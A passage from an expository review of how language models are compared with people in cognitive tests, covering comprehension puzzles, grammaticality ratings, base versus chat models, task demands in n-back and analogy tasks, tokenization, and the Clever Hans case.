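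The group result depends on which seven models the researchers happened to choose. They anticipated the objection that the best model should represent the rest, and replied that 51 people had made no mistakes at all, while GPT-4 had made some. This comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because it picks the best of 400 people after the fact. Suppose everyone had the same 90% chance of understanding each of their 20 puzzles and answered a repeated puzzle the same way every time. The share of people with a perfect score would be

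0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, or about 49 of the 400.

The 51 may therefore have been no better at the task than anyone else. GPT-4 had to answer all 40 puzzles, and with the same ability it would have had only a 1.5% chance of getting them all right.

### With and without rereading

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people had done well because they could look back at the statement after reading the question. They gave the puzzles to 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together, and half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

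| Who answered | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| o1, a reasoning model | 100% |
| People in the original study | 90% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, one-word replies | 81% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat, one-word replies | 76% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. Each of the 40 puzzles is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Falcon beat the people who could not reread by about one puzzle, and GPT-4 beat them by about three. The people who could reread beat GPT-4 by less than two puzzles.

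It is also unclear why the new participants did worse than the original ones even when they could reread. In the published version of the study, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to two very easy attention checks that they say the original figure included. Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out. Even if they had included them, the checks made up only 5% of the trials, so removing them would lower the original figure to (90 − 5)/95, or 89.5%, which leaves over four points unexplained. Repetition might account for some of the gap, since only the original participants saw each puzzle three times.

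Rakshit and colleagues prefer to compare the models with the group of people who could not reread. They argue that people usually hear a sentence only once, and that readers go back only when they have failed to understand. On this view, searching a statement for the answer is problem-solving rather than ordinary comprehension.

The critics reasonably reply that taking the text away from people limits them but not the models, because the statement is still in a model's input when it answers. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge that models can look back in this way. Rereading is also normal for people, and Timkey and colleagues note that readers often return to earlier parts of a text. When people could reread, they outscored every model in the original study, so its ranking stands, although their lead over GPT-4 is small.

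Neither condition matches a model's situation exactly. A model that reads from left to right processes the statement before it reaches the question. It can use the results of that processing, but unlike a person with the page in front of them, it doesn't reread the statement with the question in mind. The tests would match more closely if people and models were both given the question first.

The human score of 73% still matters because it makes a model's errors weaker evidence that the model lacks understanding. People who understand English missed more than a quarter of these puzzles when they read the statement only once, so a score of 76% or 81% can't show that Falcon or GPT-4 didn't understand the sentences. This argument doesn't apply to Bard, which scored below chance.

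In the Autonomous University of Barcelona's summary of the original study, *Your favorite virtual assistant responds to you* (2025), the study's senior author suggests that the errors may reflect flaws "inherent to language modeling as a method". Rakshit and colleagues report perfect scores for two later models, o1-mini and GPT-5, so whatever held back the models of 2023 on these puzzles was not inherent to language modeling.

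### Who decides what counts as correct

In another puzzle, "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The official answer is no, but a reader might reasonably assume that Donna kissed Molly back, as Dentella and colleagues mention. In 40% of the puzzles, the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting, which are usually mutual. People in both new groups and in the original data made more errors on these puzzles, and so did Bard and Gemini. Some of the models' errors therefore resemble people's, and some may not be failures of comprehension.

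Dentella and colleagues also describe errors that they consider distinctly non-human. One puzzle says that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and asks whether Franck was read to. Gemini replied at length that it could not be sure without knowing more, such as what John was reading. The university's summary says that such errors were "completely absent from the human responses". But every person in the study gave one-word answers, even those who were free to write more, so their responses could not have contained a bad explanation.

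The long replies were also hard to score. The original researchers marked "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly in this context" as wrong, although the correct answer was yes. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge all 840 unrestricted replies, and overruled the original score only if at least 80% of a reply's judges disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 replies marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, a net change of 137 replies that would raise the models' average by 16 percentage points. However, fewer than 80% of the judges agreed on well over a third of the replies, so no precise figure for the unrestricted format is very reliable.

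Rakshit and colleagues also measured the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to "Yes" and "No" after each puzzle, and the correct answer was the more probable one in all 40. The model's probabilities were therefore more accurate than its written answers. This doesn't show that Llama 2 did better than people, since nobody can score people this way. Leivada and colleagues had made a similar complaint about double standards in the earlier dispute over grammaticality judgments.

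Sometimes the answer key comes from linguistic theory, and ordinary speakers don't share it. Dentella and colleagues had introduced their study with a set of sentences, most of which GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 misjudged. Goldberg and colleagues asked their 120 participants to rate seven of them from 1 (completely ungrammatical) to 7 (completely grammatical):

| Sentence | Linguists' verdict | Average rating |
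| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | Grammatical | 2.08 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms. | Grammatical | 2.19 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | Grammatical | 1.44 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | Ungrammatical | 4.71 |
| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria. | Ungrammatical | 3.76 |
| More people have been to Russia than I have. | Ungrammatical | 4.85 |
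| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | Ungrammatical | 1.71 |

The researchers count any average rating above 3.5 as "grammatical", so people contradict the linguists on six of the seven sentences. But the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. With 4 as the cut-off, people also agree with the linguists on the sentence about the village, which leaves five disagreements.

The linguists aren't necessarily wrong, because their theories distinguish sentences that break a rule from sentences that are merely hard to process. But a model that rejects "Dogs dogs dog dogs" does what most people do, so its answer isn't evidence that it differs from people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring non-humans against an inflated idea of human ability.

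The remedy is to test people before deciding what the human answer is. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, did this for nine well-known tests of common sense and social reasoning. They took 30 questions from each test, and each of 117 people answered some of them by moving sliders. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on that test would answer quite differently from most people.

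### Practice for people, none for models

The clearest case of unequal preparation is a 2022 study described in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024). The study tested people and language models on difficult nested sentences. In a nested sentence such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the reader has to match "keys" with "are" while matching "man" with "holds" in between. People did better than the models, but they had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences.

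In 2023 Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few worked examples to make the comparison with people fairer. The models then did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the original comparison had made the task easier for people in ways unrelated to grammar, a problem that also arises in tests of models alone.

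A few examples are unlikely to have taught the models a rule this complicated. They more likely showed the models which of their existing abilities to use. Even if the examples did teach the rule, the people's training could have done the same, so this is no reason to withhold examples from the models alone. It is harder to say how much help counts as equal, because nobody knows how many worked examples are equivalent to one session of training with feedback.

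### Base model or chat model?

All seven models in the puzzle study were chat models. A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and then gets further training, known as post-training, to follow instructions and give useful answers. Its errors may therefore be weak evidence of what models learn from next-word prediction.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026) compares the two kinds of model on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. The paper's co-authors include Dentella, Günther and Leivada, and the collection includes people's answers to the puzzles. Each transcript contains the instructions, the items and all the participant's answers, so the model predicts each answer from the same history the person had. This removes several of the mismatches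 in the puzzle dispute.

The researchers scored each model by the average surprisal of people's actual answers, so lower is better. This rewards matching people, not being right. Suppose 85% of people answer "yes" to a question, which is the correct answer. Using natural logarithms, two models would score as follows:

Model that gives "yes" 85%: −(0.85 × ln 0.85 + 0.15 × ln 0.15) = 0.42

Model that gives "yes" 99%: −(0.85 × ln 0.99 + 0.15 × ln 0.01) = 0.70

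The second model is more often right, but it is a worse model of people because it leaves almost no room for their errors.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across three families of open models. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but the gap has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5. The gap was largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the field that the tests in this report come from.

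After post-training, the models' most probable answers matched people's less often. Excess certainty, as in the example, cannot fully explain this, because it alone would not change how often those answers matched. But further training does not always have this effect. For example, a model called Centaur, further trained on people's answers in experiments, predicted such answers better, even on new tasks.

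Researchers who want to know how people process language should normally prefer a base model, while those who want to know whether an assistant understands its users have to test the assistant. Ying and colleagues make a related distinction between "human-level", which means scoring as well as people, and "human-like", which means answering as they do, errors included. GPT-5 scores better than people on the puzzles, so it is not human-like.

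### Is one model a sample of participants?

Researchers also disagree about how to count models. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) treats separate conversations with GPT-4o as separate participants. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of invented words, asks each model every question three times and keeps the majority answer, so each model counts as one participant. With one of the study's prompts, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% of the items in one experiment and 36% in another. Choosing at random between the two options would produce 25%. Another three runs would therefore often have given a different majority answer, and reporting only that answer hides this variation.

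Running one model a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of how likely it is to give each answer, but no information about other models, just as questioning one person a thousand times reveals little about the population. The runs also have to be independent. Rakshit and colleagues infer from the replies in the puzzle study that the models could see earlier questions, so a repeated question may have served as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

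Even when a model's answers have the same average as people's, their pattern can be different. Suppose 30% of people always assume that a kiss is mutual, and two puzzles depend on this. Those 30% get both wrong, and everyone else gets both right. A model that makes the assumption in a random 30% of its answers has the same average score, but the results look quite different:

| | Both wrong | One wrong | Both right |
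| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Independent runs of the model | 9% | 42% | 49% |

Because one person's errors tend to be correlated, Ying and colleagues recommend building a simulated population from individuals who are each consistent, not from unrelated answers by one model.

A common way to attempt this is to give the model a persona. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), for example, the prompt describes a real participant's background and attitudes and instructs the model to answer as that person, so that each run has a human counterpart. Binz and colleagues tested whether details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results help a model predict a particular person's answers. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Personas may make a model's answers more varied, but on this evidence they are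 not a substitute for a sample of real people.

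## Failures caused by the demands of the task

Models that had failed on nested sentences did well after seeing a few worked examples, so the first version of that test must have measured something besides grammar. Developmental psychologists would look for a task demand, a feature that makes a test harder for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

Hu and Frank use arithmetic to explain how a task's demands differ from its difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum more difficult, and a child who can add 3 and 5 but not 378 and 595 knows less arithmetic than one who can do both. Turning 3 + 5 into a story about apples adds a demand, because the child also has to follow the story and work out which numbers to add. A child who fails only the story version may still be able to add. A story can also help, for instance if its subject is familiar. Removing a demand should therefore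 make the test a more direct measure of the ability, but it doesn't always make the test easier.

### Do demands hurt weaker models more?

Hu and Levy had already found that models usually do worse when they have to answer a question about language than when researchers read their probabilities directly. Hu and Frank asked whether such demands lower the performance of weak models more than that of strong ones. They took the idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

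If a weak model lacks an ability, it should do badly on both low-demand and high-demand tests of it. If it has the ability but can't handle the added demand, it should do badly only on the high-demand test. A stronger model can handle both tests, so its two scores should be closer together. Hu and Frank therefore predicted that the difference between the scores, the "demand gap", would shrink as models become more capable.

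They tested this with two contrasts, production versus forced choice and metalinguistic prompts versus direct measurement, and applied each to two abilities:

| Ability | Materials | High-demand test | Low-demand test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analogical reasoning | Grids of digits with the last entry missing | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of fixed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Problems whose obvious answer is wrong | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the obvious answer |
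| Word prediction | Short passages without their last word, from a dataset called LAMBADA | Measure the word's probability after a question about what comes next | Measure its probability after the passage alone |
| Grammaticality judgment | 650 pairs from BLiMP, and pairs based on the sentences of Dentella and colleagues | Ask which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

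In one of the reflective problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The obvious answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

The 13 models were open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. For the three tasks scored by accuracy, Hu and Frank calculated the gap from the share of correct answers p on each test:

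gap = ln(p_low / (1 − p_low)) − ln(p_high / (1 − p_high))

A small model that gets 70% right on the low-demand test and 50% on the high-demand one has a gap of 0.85 in log odds, while a large model that gets 90% and 85% has a gap of 0.46. For word prediction, the gap is the difference between the missing word's log probabilities in the two tests.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger for all four abilities. The trend was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), analogical reasoning (p = 0.009) and, only just, grammaticality (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. The main exception was the Pythia models, whose gap hardly changed with size in three of the four tasks. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because Pythia was trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. The OLMo models showed no clear change on grammaticality either. Neither family did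 appreciably better than chance when asked which sentence was more correct.

Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints from the training of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo on analogies and word prediction. The low-demand tests revealed both abilities earlier in training. In word prediction, the probability of the missing word after the passage alone rose quickly and levelled off, while its probability after the question kept rising.

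The contrast between production and forced choice is the weaker evidence, because it is also affected by guessing. A model that guesses at random is right half the time when it chooses between two answers, but almost never when it writes its own. A model without any ability would therefore show a gap too, and the gap would close as the ability grew, whatever the demands. Forced choice can also be misleading. On the reflective problems, small models did better at it than large ones without having solved the problems. They slightly preferred the right answer to the obvious one, but gave other, odder answers a far higher probability than either. Large models strongly preferred the obvious answer.

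Luck can't explain the results for grammaticality, where guessing earns 50% on both tests, or for word prediction, which involves no guessing. These results support the narrower conclusion that asking a question about language lowers the performance of small base models more than that of large ones. Hu and Frank use size and training only as rough stand-ins for the resources a model has to handle a task's demands, and they don't claim that a small model resembles a young child.

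### Poor memory or the wrong task?

The n-back task is a standard test of working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind while using them. People see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In 2024, Dongyu Gong and others reported that GPT-3.5 did much worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and concluded that it had a working memory limit of about three items, similar to people's.

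Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that models might be doing a different task from the one they were given. They used the same 50 sequences of 24 letters for each n, but had the model name the earlier letter as well as say whether it was identical to the current one. In the 2-back task, the right answer at the end of the sequence "r, t, k, t" is that t and t are identical. A model that answers that t and k are different is wrong, but would be right in the 1-back task. If the model has misunderstood the task, its errors should follow this pattern, rather than vary as they would if its memory were poor.

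Each test began with a complete example sequence and its answers. These are the shares of letters that four of the eight models named correctly:

| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen did the 1-back task nearly perfectly whatever the instructions were, and it gave 1-back answers the highest probability even after the example. Gemma started with the right task but drifted, and by the middle of a 2-back sequence its answers fitted the 1-back task better. Hu and Lewis replaced some of Gemma's earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more of these its input contained, the more often it gave 1-back answers itself, so it was partly copying its own mistakes. Hu and Lewis believe that GPT-3.5 drifted too, although their detailed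 results are for Gemma.

They also gave models the kind of practice that people get, with sequences of only four letters and feedback after each attempt. Qwen made ten attempts and never got two in a row right. Remembering four letters takes little memory, so this is the best evidence that Qwen had not understood the task. The practice didn't suit every model, though, and it lowered Llama's 3-back score from 93% to 62%.

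Llama also did well far beyond three items. When its input contained an example of every level from 1-back up, it named 72% of the letters correctly at 10-back. It was right 85% of the time about whether the letters matched, compared with 67% for a program that always answered "different". In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of drift in a version where an X moves around a grid. The probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models they analysed best fitted a 1-back comparison, whether the instructions asked for 1-, 2- or 3-back.

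Misunderstanding is not the whole explanation, though, because even Llama got worse as n increased. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with all the earlier answers filled in correctly so that a model could not drift by copying its own errors. The answers then fitted the instructed task best in 76 of 90 cases, and the exceptions were all small models at 4-back or higher. Even so, the median d′, which is zero at chance and rises as a model better distinguishes matches from non-matches, fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. Hu and Lewis were right about their weakest model, but a model that understands the task can still get worse as n grows.

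### Too few steps, or two methods in conflict

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three reasons why a model might fail at something it is able to do. The first is auxiliary task demands. In their example, asking a model a question about grammar hides an ability that its probabilities show.

A model can also fail because its computation at test time is limited. It does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, which may not be enough for a problem with many steps, just as a student may fail to multiply two long numbers mentally but manage it on paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat part of its calculation as often as the researcher likes. In one problem, someone puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. With the question and the model's parameters unchanged, Huginn ranked "jars" above "glow sticks" as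 the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, but ranked the correct answer, "glow sticks", higher after more.

Ordinary models can get extra steps by writing out their reasoning before they answer. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to keep track of what it knows. No model did notably better than chance when it had to answer immediately, but several recent ones reached human level when they could reason first.

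Extra reasoning steps don't always help. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave models text-based pattern puzzles with eight possible answers, and the models that could turn reasoning off did better without it. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found that Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it. So an experimenter who blames a failure on too little computation has to show that more computation helps.

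The third reason is interference, in which another process disrupts a working method that the model has learned. Millière and Rathkopf's example is a small transformer trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorises the sums in its training data and later develops a general method. For a while it has both, and the memorised answers worsen its performance on new sums until further training removes them. A test during that period would underestimate the network's ability.

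Gong found something similar in the n-back task. Many errors involved lures, letters that match the current one but are one place too near or too far back. At 2-back, the models wrongly accepted a median of 79% of these lures but only 4% of other non-matches. The models' hidden states contained the information needed to reject the lures, since a simple classifier could use them to separate lures from true matches almost perfectly. Gong then removed half of the information identifying the other letters, leaving the target intact. This raised d′ in 42 of 43 comparisons. The largest model's d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the 2.42 it scored at 2-back without the intervention.

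Whether this interference excuses the models' failures is debatable. Some theories hold that human working memory is also limited by competition between items at the moment of use. If resisting such competition is part of working memory, Gong's models failed at the ability itself. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability being tested, and interference from the other letters in a memory test may not be independent of working memory.

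Interference can also produce right answers. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open models on 192 stories in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. Each model completed a sentence about either where the second character "thinks" the object is or where that character goes to get it. "Thinks" improved the models' answers when the character had a false belief, but made them worse when the belief was true. They suggest that models have learned from ordinary text that "thinks" often signals a mistaken belief.

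Excusing the errors about true beliefs on these grounds also means discounting some of the successes with false beliefs. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, whereas the demand gap did not grow with model size.

### Letters that a model cannot see

A model may also fail because of the form in which it receives text. Many models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The word may reach a model as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the failure to a limit of perception rather than of thought. Similarly, a child who can't read can know the word without knowing its spelling.

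This explanation is plausible, but tests of it have given mixed results. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o, about words of four to ten letters. On average, they counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. These are the average correlations with accuracy for two of the tasks:

| Property of the word | Counting a letter | Finding its first occurrence |
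| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of letters in the word | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Length of the token that contains the letter | – | −0.23 |

The number of tokens in a word had almost no effect on how well models counted its letters. Counting was harder in longer words and in words where the letter occurred more often. But when a model had to locate a letter, errors were more likely if the token containing it was longer. Tokenization therefore seems to explain some of the errors in locating letters and few of the errors in counting them.

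Larni and colleagues separated the effects of tokenization and familiarity by comparing English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings are unfamiliar, but tokenizers break them into shorter pieces (1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English words). If unfamiliarity were the main problem, the random strings should have been harder. Of 197 comparisons across eight open models, six tasks and several test conditions, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This is good evidence that tokens can hide letters from a model, but most comparisons showed no detectable difference between the words and the random strings.

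Models can partly overcome the limit. Given four examples, a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters gave the right number of characters in a string 70% of the time, and one with 27 billion did so 96% of the time, although both still received tokens. But the best model got under 7% right when it had to extract the text between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words. That task also requires counting through hundreds or thousands of characters, so tokenization is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

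A correct answer to the well-known question of how many r's are in "strawberry" now proves little about whether a model can count letters. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly, but small changes such as an extra r could still mislead them. The paper suggests that companies trained their models on this question. Its examples are a handful of screenshots, so they don't show how common such errors were.

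### Can any failure be excused this way?

A failure can have so many causes that someone who believes in a model's ability can always find one to blame. For example, when models failed on altered analogy problems, defenders replied that the problems required counting. If researchers blame the test for every failure but credit the model for every success, no result could count against the model.

The explanation is worth taking seriously when it meets three conditions:

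- The researchers name the demand before they see the results.
- Removing the demand restores the model's performance.
- The model also fails a control task that has the demand but does not require the ability.

Hu and Frank meet the first condition better than most. They named the task demands in advance and made a prediction that could have turned out false. The prediction wasn't clearly confirmed for reflective reasoning.

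The second condition needs care, because removing a demand can also remove the need for the ability being tested. Hu and Lewis tried a version of the n-back task in which the model recited the last few letters before each answer. Even the weakest models improved greatly. But people in an n-back experiment don't have time to recite the letters, and a model that has just written them down doesn't need to look further back for them. Hu and Lewis therefore report this result only for comparison. Running an n-gram model on the easier version is also a useful precaution in tests of grammar.

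A control task can support or refute the explanation that a model failed because of demands other than the ability being tested. The four-letter practice sequences supported it, since they kept the n-back instructions but needed very little memory, and Qwen still failed them. A control used by Liang and colleagues refuted one such explanation. Their vision–language model did much worse on the n-back task when the grids were images than when they were text. But when it was shown single grids and asked which cell contained the X, it got 77–82% right with images and 54–70% with text, so trouble reading the images can't explain its worse n-back performance with them.

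Metalinguistic prompts have met the first two conditions but, in Hu and Frank's study, not the third. A suitable control would use the same format for a question that requires no grammar, such as which of two sentences contains the word "dog". If a small model failed that as well, its wrong answers about grammar would be weak evidence of what grammar it has learned. If it passed, the question format alone could not explain the wrong answers about grammar, though the model might still not know what "grammatically correct" means.

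These conditions can also show that an explanation is true but incomplete, as Gong's experiment did for drift in the n-back task.

### Easy for people, hard for a model

Evelina Leivada and other critics of Hu and Frank argue that judging a sentence is extremely easy for people, so there is no justification for calling it a demanding task.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that what counts as a demand depends on the system being tested. Their criterion is whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from some other part. A task that adults find easy may still be demanding for a model, or even for young children, who speak grammatically before they can reliably judge whether sentences are grammatical.

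The critics' point is stronger when the claim is about judgment itself, as in the original study by Dentella and colleagues. Judging is then the ability being tested, so the demands of judging can't explain away a wrong answer.

Haznitrama and colleagues found direct evidence that the same task can make different demands on people and models. In their test, players search a set of boxes for hidden tokens and lose points for reopening boxes needlessly. The models received a record of all their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember them. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 without this record and 0.98 with it, which suggests that memory was their main difficulty. Several models scored close to zero on the harder version with images, even with the record. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with images alone to 0.99 with images and a text description, although the text contained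 no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have. For GPT-5, trouble reading the images would explain the improvement at least as well.

The researchers also sorted the errors by type. Weaker models more often chose boxes that didn't exist or gave uninterpretable answers. Stronger models more often reopened boxes even though they had enough information to tell that the boxes were empty. Only this reopening is much evidence of a problem with working memory, because a model that names a nonexistent box may not have understood the picture.

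## Checking how a model reached its answer

Two models can lose the same points through different mistakes, as in the box test. They can also reach the same correct answers in different ways. Psychologists saw how correct answers can mislead with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a German horse named Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to add, read, name dates and recognise musical notes. An inquiry found no trickery, and Hans answered some forty people, not just his owner, Mr von Osten.

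*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained this. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, so a tired or distracted horse would have done badly in both kinds of trial. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, and neither heard the other's number.

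| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Find a written word in a row of signs | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

Hans also had to see the questioner to answer correctly. With large blinders on, he got 89% of answers right when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was certainly out of view. An earlier test with smaller blinders was misleading because Hans could sometimes peer over the edge. If Pfungst had counted the trials where Hans might have seen the questioner as blind, about half of the "blind" answers would have been right.

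The cue was a tiny movement. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they raised their heads without realising it, and Hans stopped. The horse's errors fit this explanation. In a series that Pfungst prints, Hans tapped too many times whenever von Osten didn't know the number, as if waiting for a signal. For example, he tapped 14 times for an 8 and 17 times for a 10. People who knew the signals could also make Hans start and stop as they pleased.

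Pfungst had altered the test, studied the errors and manipulated the suspected cause. Researchers can do all of these with language models.

### A scrambled alphabet

A letter-string analogy asks, for example, how "i j k l" should change if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e". Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, three psychologists reported that GPT-3 solved most types of these analogies better than the average of 57 students, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. But GPT-3's training text contained many alphabetical sequences, so it might have relied on those.

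Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) by giving GPT-3 problems with a scrambled alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f". A solver who has grasped the rule should be able to apply it to any order of letters the problem supplies, but GPT-3 did worse with the scrambled alphabet than with the usual one.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three models. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped when the alphabet was changed, most of all with symbols. People and models differed less on harder problems, because people did badly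 too. People also outscored the models on the simplest problems with the ordinary alphabet. They had done better than the students in the 2023 study, so whether GPT-3 ever matched people depends on which group it is compared with.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answer critics of their 2023 work. They argue that problems with a scrambled alphabet also require counting, which language models do badly, because a solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it typically used to look up the positions. It then solved 70 of 120 problems, about as many as people would. Without code it did significantly worse. Its results were nearly the same with a second scrambled alphabet that had never been online, so it had not memorised the answers.

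This supports the counting explanation but does not isolate it, because the version with code could also write out its reasoning, while the version without code had to give only its answer. Writing out the reasoning may have helped on its own.

As a control, Lewis and Mitchell had also asked the models which letter came before or after a given one in each alphabet, and the models were usually right. Trouble finding the next letter therefore can't fully explain failures on problems that only require moving one place. Trouble counting better explains failures on problems that require moving two places, but even there it is hard to separate from trouble with the analogy. In 9 of 10 problems of one type, GPT-4 did not use its code to measure the step in the example, took it to be one place instead of two, and got the answer wrong. Webb and colleagues attribute these errors to counting, but noticing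 the size of the step is also part of finding the rule.

Newer models show that the obstacle was not permanent. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 600 scrambled-alphabet problems with each step size:

| Model | One place (%) | Two places (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
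| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in the study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems. The new scores don't settle the old dispute, because GPT-5.4 may be better than GPT-4 at counting, at analogies or at both. Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, and they used existing problems that may have been in the models' training data.

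Lewis and Mitchell altered another of the original tests without adding any counting. In this test, the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits, which had always been the last entry. When they moved the gap to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either's accuracy. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine versions of a simple grid, so it probably understood the format.

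This result is harder to explain away than the one with letters, but it may still not show that GPT-4 is unable to reason by analogy. Filling a gap at the end means continuing a text, which language models learn to do, but filling an earlier gap means working out an entry from what follows it. GPT-4 may have had a method for finding the pattern that worked in only one direction, which would be a real but narrower limit.

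### What the errors have in common

A wrong answer can show which rule the solver followed. In one scrambled-alphabet problem, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", and the solver has to change "h r q a j" in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, which gives "j r q a h". But the example also fits the simpler rule of swapping the second and fourth letters, which gives "h a q r j". Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

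Errors that follow a valid alternative rule are weak evidence that a solver cannot reason by analogy. They may also have lowered the newer scores. On two-place problems that require repairing a faulty sequence, Qwen3.8-27B got 3% right and GLM-5.3 got 7%. All ten of GPT-4's errors on problems of this type had followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct, so we can't tell from their scores whether the newer models' errors did too.

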